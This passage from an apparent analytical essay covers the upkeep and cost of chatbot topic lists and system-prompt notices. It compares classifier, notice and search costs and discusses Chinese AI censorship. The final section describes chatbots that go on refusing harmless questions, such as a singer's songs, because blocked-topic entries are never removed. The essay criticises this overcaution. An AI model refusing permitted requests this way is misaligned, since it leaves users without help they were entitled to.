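Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) describes how large numbers of human censors used to search Chinese social media and news for sensitive keywords. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AI tools now do the first scan, but human reviewers still make the final judgments, particularly in ambiguous cases. The work is also difficult to outsource abroad, because foreign workers often don't know the culture well enough to decode the slang that Chinese internet users invent to get around the filters.

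Accuracy filtering is easier in one respect, because people asking about a scandal usually have no reason to disguise the topic. But they still use nicknames, abbreviations and jokes, and a literal translation of a keyword list would miss most of them. A company that supports ten languages therefore has to pay for people who follow the news in each one, as well as for translation.

### The upkeep of an older model

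Anthropic has published six dated versions of Haiku 4.5's system prompt, so it has revised the text at least five times.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | First version |
| 19 November 2025 | Product details, description of automatic reminders |
| 18 January 2026 | Lists of models and products |
| 7 October 2026 | Export-controls notice, eating-disorder helpline, children's medicines, lists of models and products |
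| 23 October 2026 | Haiku 4.5 described as an earlier generation, more product details |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replace the 5.1 versions |

All five revisions changed information about Anthropic's own products. Only the one on 7 October added facts about outside events, and none removed any. This is far fewer than five new entries a week. Anthropic relies mainly on search and general rules, and writes a notice only in exceptional cases.

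The older model still needs regular work. Anthropic released three of the six versions within 33 days in autumn 2026, a year after the model's release, and it already counted the model as an earlier generation when it released the last two. On 9 November the company also updated the prompts for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so one new product led to edits for at least four older models.

Before that, Anthropic published no new version for 262 days, from January to October 2026. The eating-disorder entry in Opus 4.6's prompt included a warning about the disconnected NEDA helpline when the model was released on 5 February, but Haiku 4.5's published prompt didn't include it until 7 October, eight months later. Anthropic only had to copy the existing text. Haiku 4.5 may have learned of the closure in training, and some users get unpublished versions of the prompt, so these dates don't show whether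 anyone received the old number.

The February text also misnamed the recommended organisation slightly, as the National Alliance for "Eating Disorder", and Anthropic had corrected it by 30 October. Until that day, Opus 4.6's prompt still described the model as "the most advanced and intelligent" Claude model, more than six months after Opus 4.7 was released. These errors are small, but an employee who reread the prompt every two weeks would have caught them in the spring.

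### Prices of search, prompt text and classifiers

Human work costs about the same however many people use the chatbot, but computing costs grow with every message. Anthropic's *Pricing*, which lists what outside developers pay, allows a rough comparison. The company's own costs are presumably lower. The price depends on how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) the model processes.

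Web search costs $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, and the developer also pays for the text it retrieves. An average web page has about 2,500 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 charges $8 per million input tokens, so reading three pages costs six cents, which brings the total for the search to seven cents. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same basic fee for its search tool, with page text charged separately. For some simpler models, the fee is $25 per 1,000 searches and the page text is free.

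Text in the system prompt is much cheaper, because the software can store the processed text and reuse it. This is called caching, and it cuts Fable 5.2's price for repeated text from $8 to $0.20 per million tokens. The export-controls notice has about 140 words, or roughly 200 tokens, so reading it from the cache costs about $0.00004.

Claude Haiku 5.5 can stand in for the classifier, since Anthropic recommends it for tasks such as classification. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.01 per million cached input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Suppose a message has 300 tokens, the list has 130 topics described in 20 tokens each, and the label has 10 tokens.

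The table gives the added cost for a million messages to Fable 5.2, assuming the classifier flags 1% of them and a search reads three pages.

| Method | Calculation | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| One notice in every prompt | 200 tokens, cached | $40 |
| 130 notices in every prompt | 26,000 tokens, cached | $5,200 |
| Classifier only | $30 for messages, $26 for the list, $5 for labels | $61 |
| Classifier, then a notice for flagged messages | $61 + $16 | $77 |
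| Classifier, then a search for flagged messages | $61 + $700 | $761 |
| Search for every message | 1,000,000 × $0.07 | $70,000 |

A classifier would save little or nothing on a single notice, so Anthropic's practice of putting two or three in every prompt makes economic sense. With 130 notices, the classifier is nearly 70 times cheaper. For 100 million messages a day at these prices, putting all 130 notices in every prompt would cost $520,000 a day, while the classifier with notices would cost $7,700. With the long prompt, the model could also bring up any of the 130 subjects when users hadn't asked about them.

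Older models need the most notices, and adding notices to them can cost the most. Cached text costs $1.50 per million tokens on Claude Opus 4.1, seven and a half times as much as on Fable 5.2, so the same 130 notices would cost $39,000 per million messages.

The comparison leaves out labour, and including it favours search. Suppose the two maintainers and four watchers from the earlier example each cost $100,000 a year (another invented figure). Their $600,000 would pay for about 8.6 million searches, or some 23,500 a day. For a small service, searching more often is probably cheaper than maintaining a list, and it also works for controversies that no employee has noticed. For a very large service, the staff cost less than the extra searches would, and a short list can save enough searches to pay for itself.

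The cheapest method in the table, inserting a notice into a flagged conversation, depends on the quality of the list's entries. A search costs about 44 times as much ($0.07 against $0.0016), but it can find pages newer than anything the company has written. Using the classifier to trigger a search also reduces upkeep, because the list then needs only the names of subjects, not facts that could go out of date.

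### When outdated entries block harmless questions

Suppose a company adds a singer to its chatbot's list of blocked topics during her criminal trial. The jury acquits her and news coverage ends, but nobody removes the entry. A year later the chatbot still refuses to discuss her songs. Keeping the outdated entry takes no staff time and hardly any computing, so it doesn't appear in any budget.

When a topic stays on the list too long, users get unhelpful refusals. Most of them don't complain and usually just look elsewhere. People are more likely to share a screenshot of a false statement. A company that relies on complaints to update its list will therefore add topics readily and remove them slowly.

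The errors add up across a list. If each entry wrongly matches one unrelated message in 10,000, and the errors are independent, then

share of harmless messages matched = 1 − 0.9999^(number of entries).

When a topic list has 130 entries, 1.3% of harmless messages match at least one. If nobody removes entries for two years, the list reaches 520 and the share rises to 5.1%. These matches do the most harm when the entry triggers a refusal.

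China's standard formally limits such refusals. Companies must answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal or harmful content, and the model may refuse at most 5% of the test questions it should answer. Those questions must include ones about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by refusing everything political. But in a sample of 300, a model can refuse 15 and still pass. The questions also need to cover only 13 broad areas, such as geography, customs and health, so the test is unlikely to reveal an old block on one singer. The standard sets a minimum size for the keyword list but no maximum, which gives companies another reason to let it grow.

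A company can find outdated blocks by reading a sample of the messages each entry has matched. If 50 recent matches for the singer are all about her music, the company should remove the block. An expiry date is simpler, because the entry disappears unless somebody renews it.

Expiry dates suit blocks better than notices. If people ask about a typical controversy for six weeks and its block stays for 26 weeks, then at any time 30 of the 130 entries cover a controversy people are still asking about, and the other 100 mostly block harmless questions. Letting blocks lapse after six weeks would cut the list to 30 entries and the reviews to 15 a week. The NEDA notice should stay as long as a model might recommend the old number.
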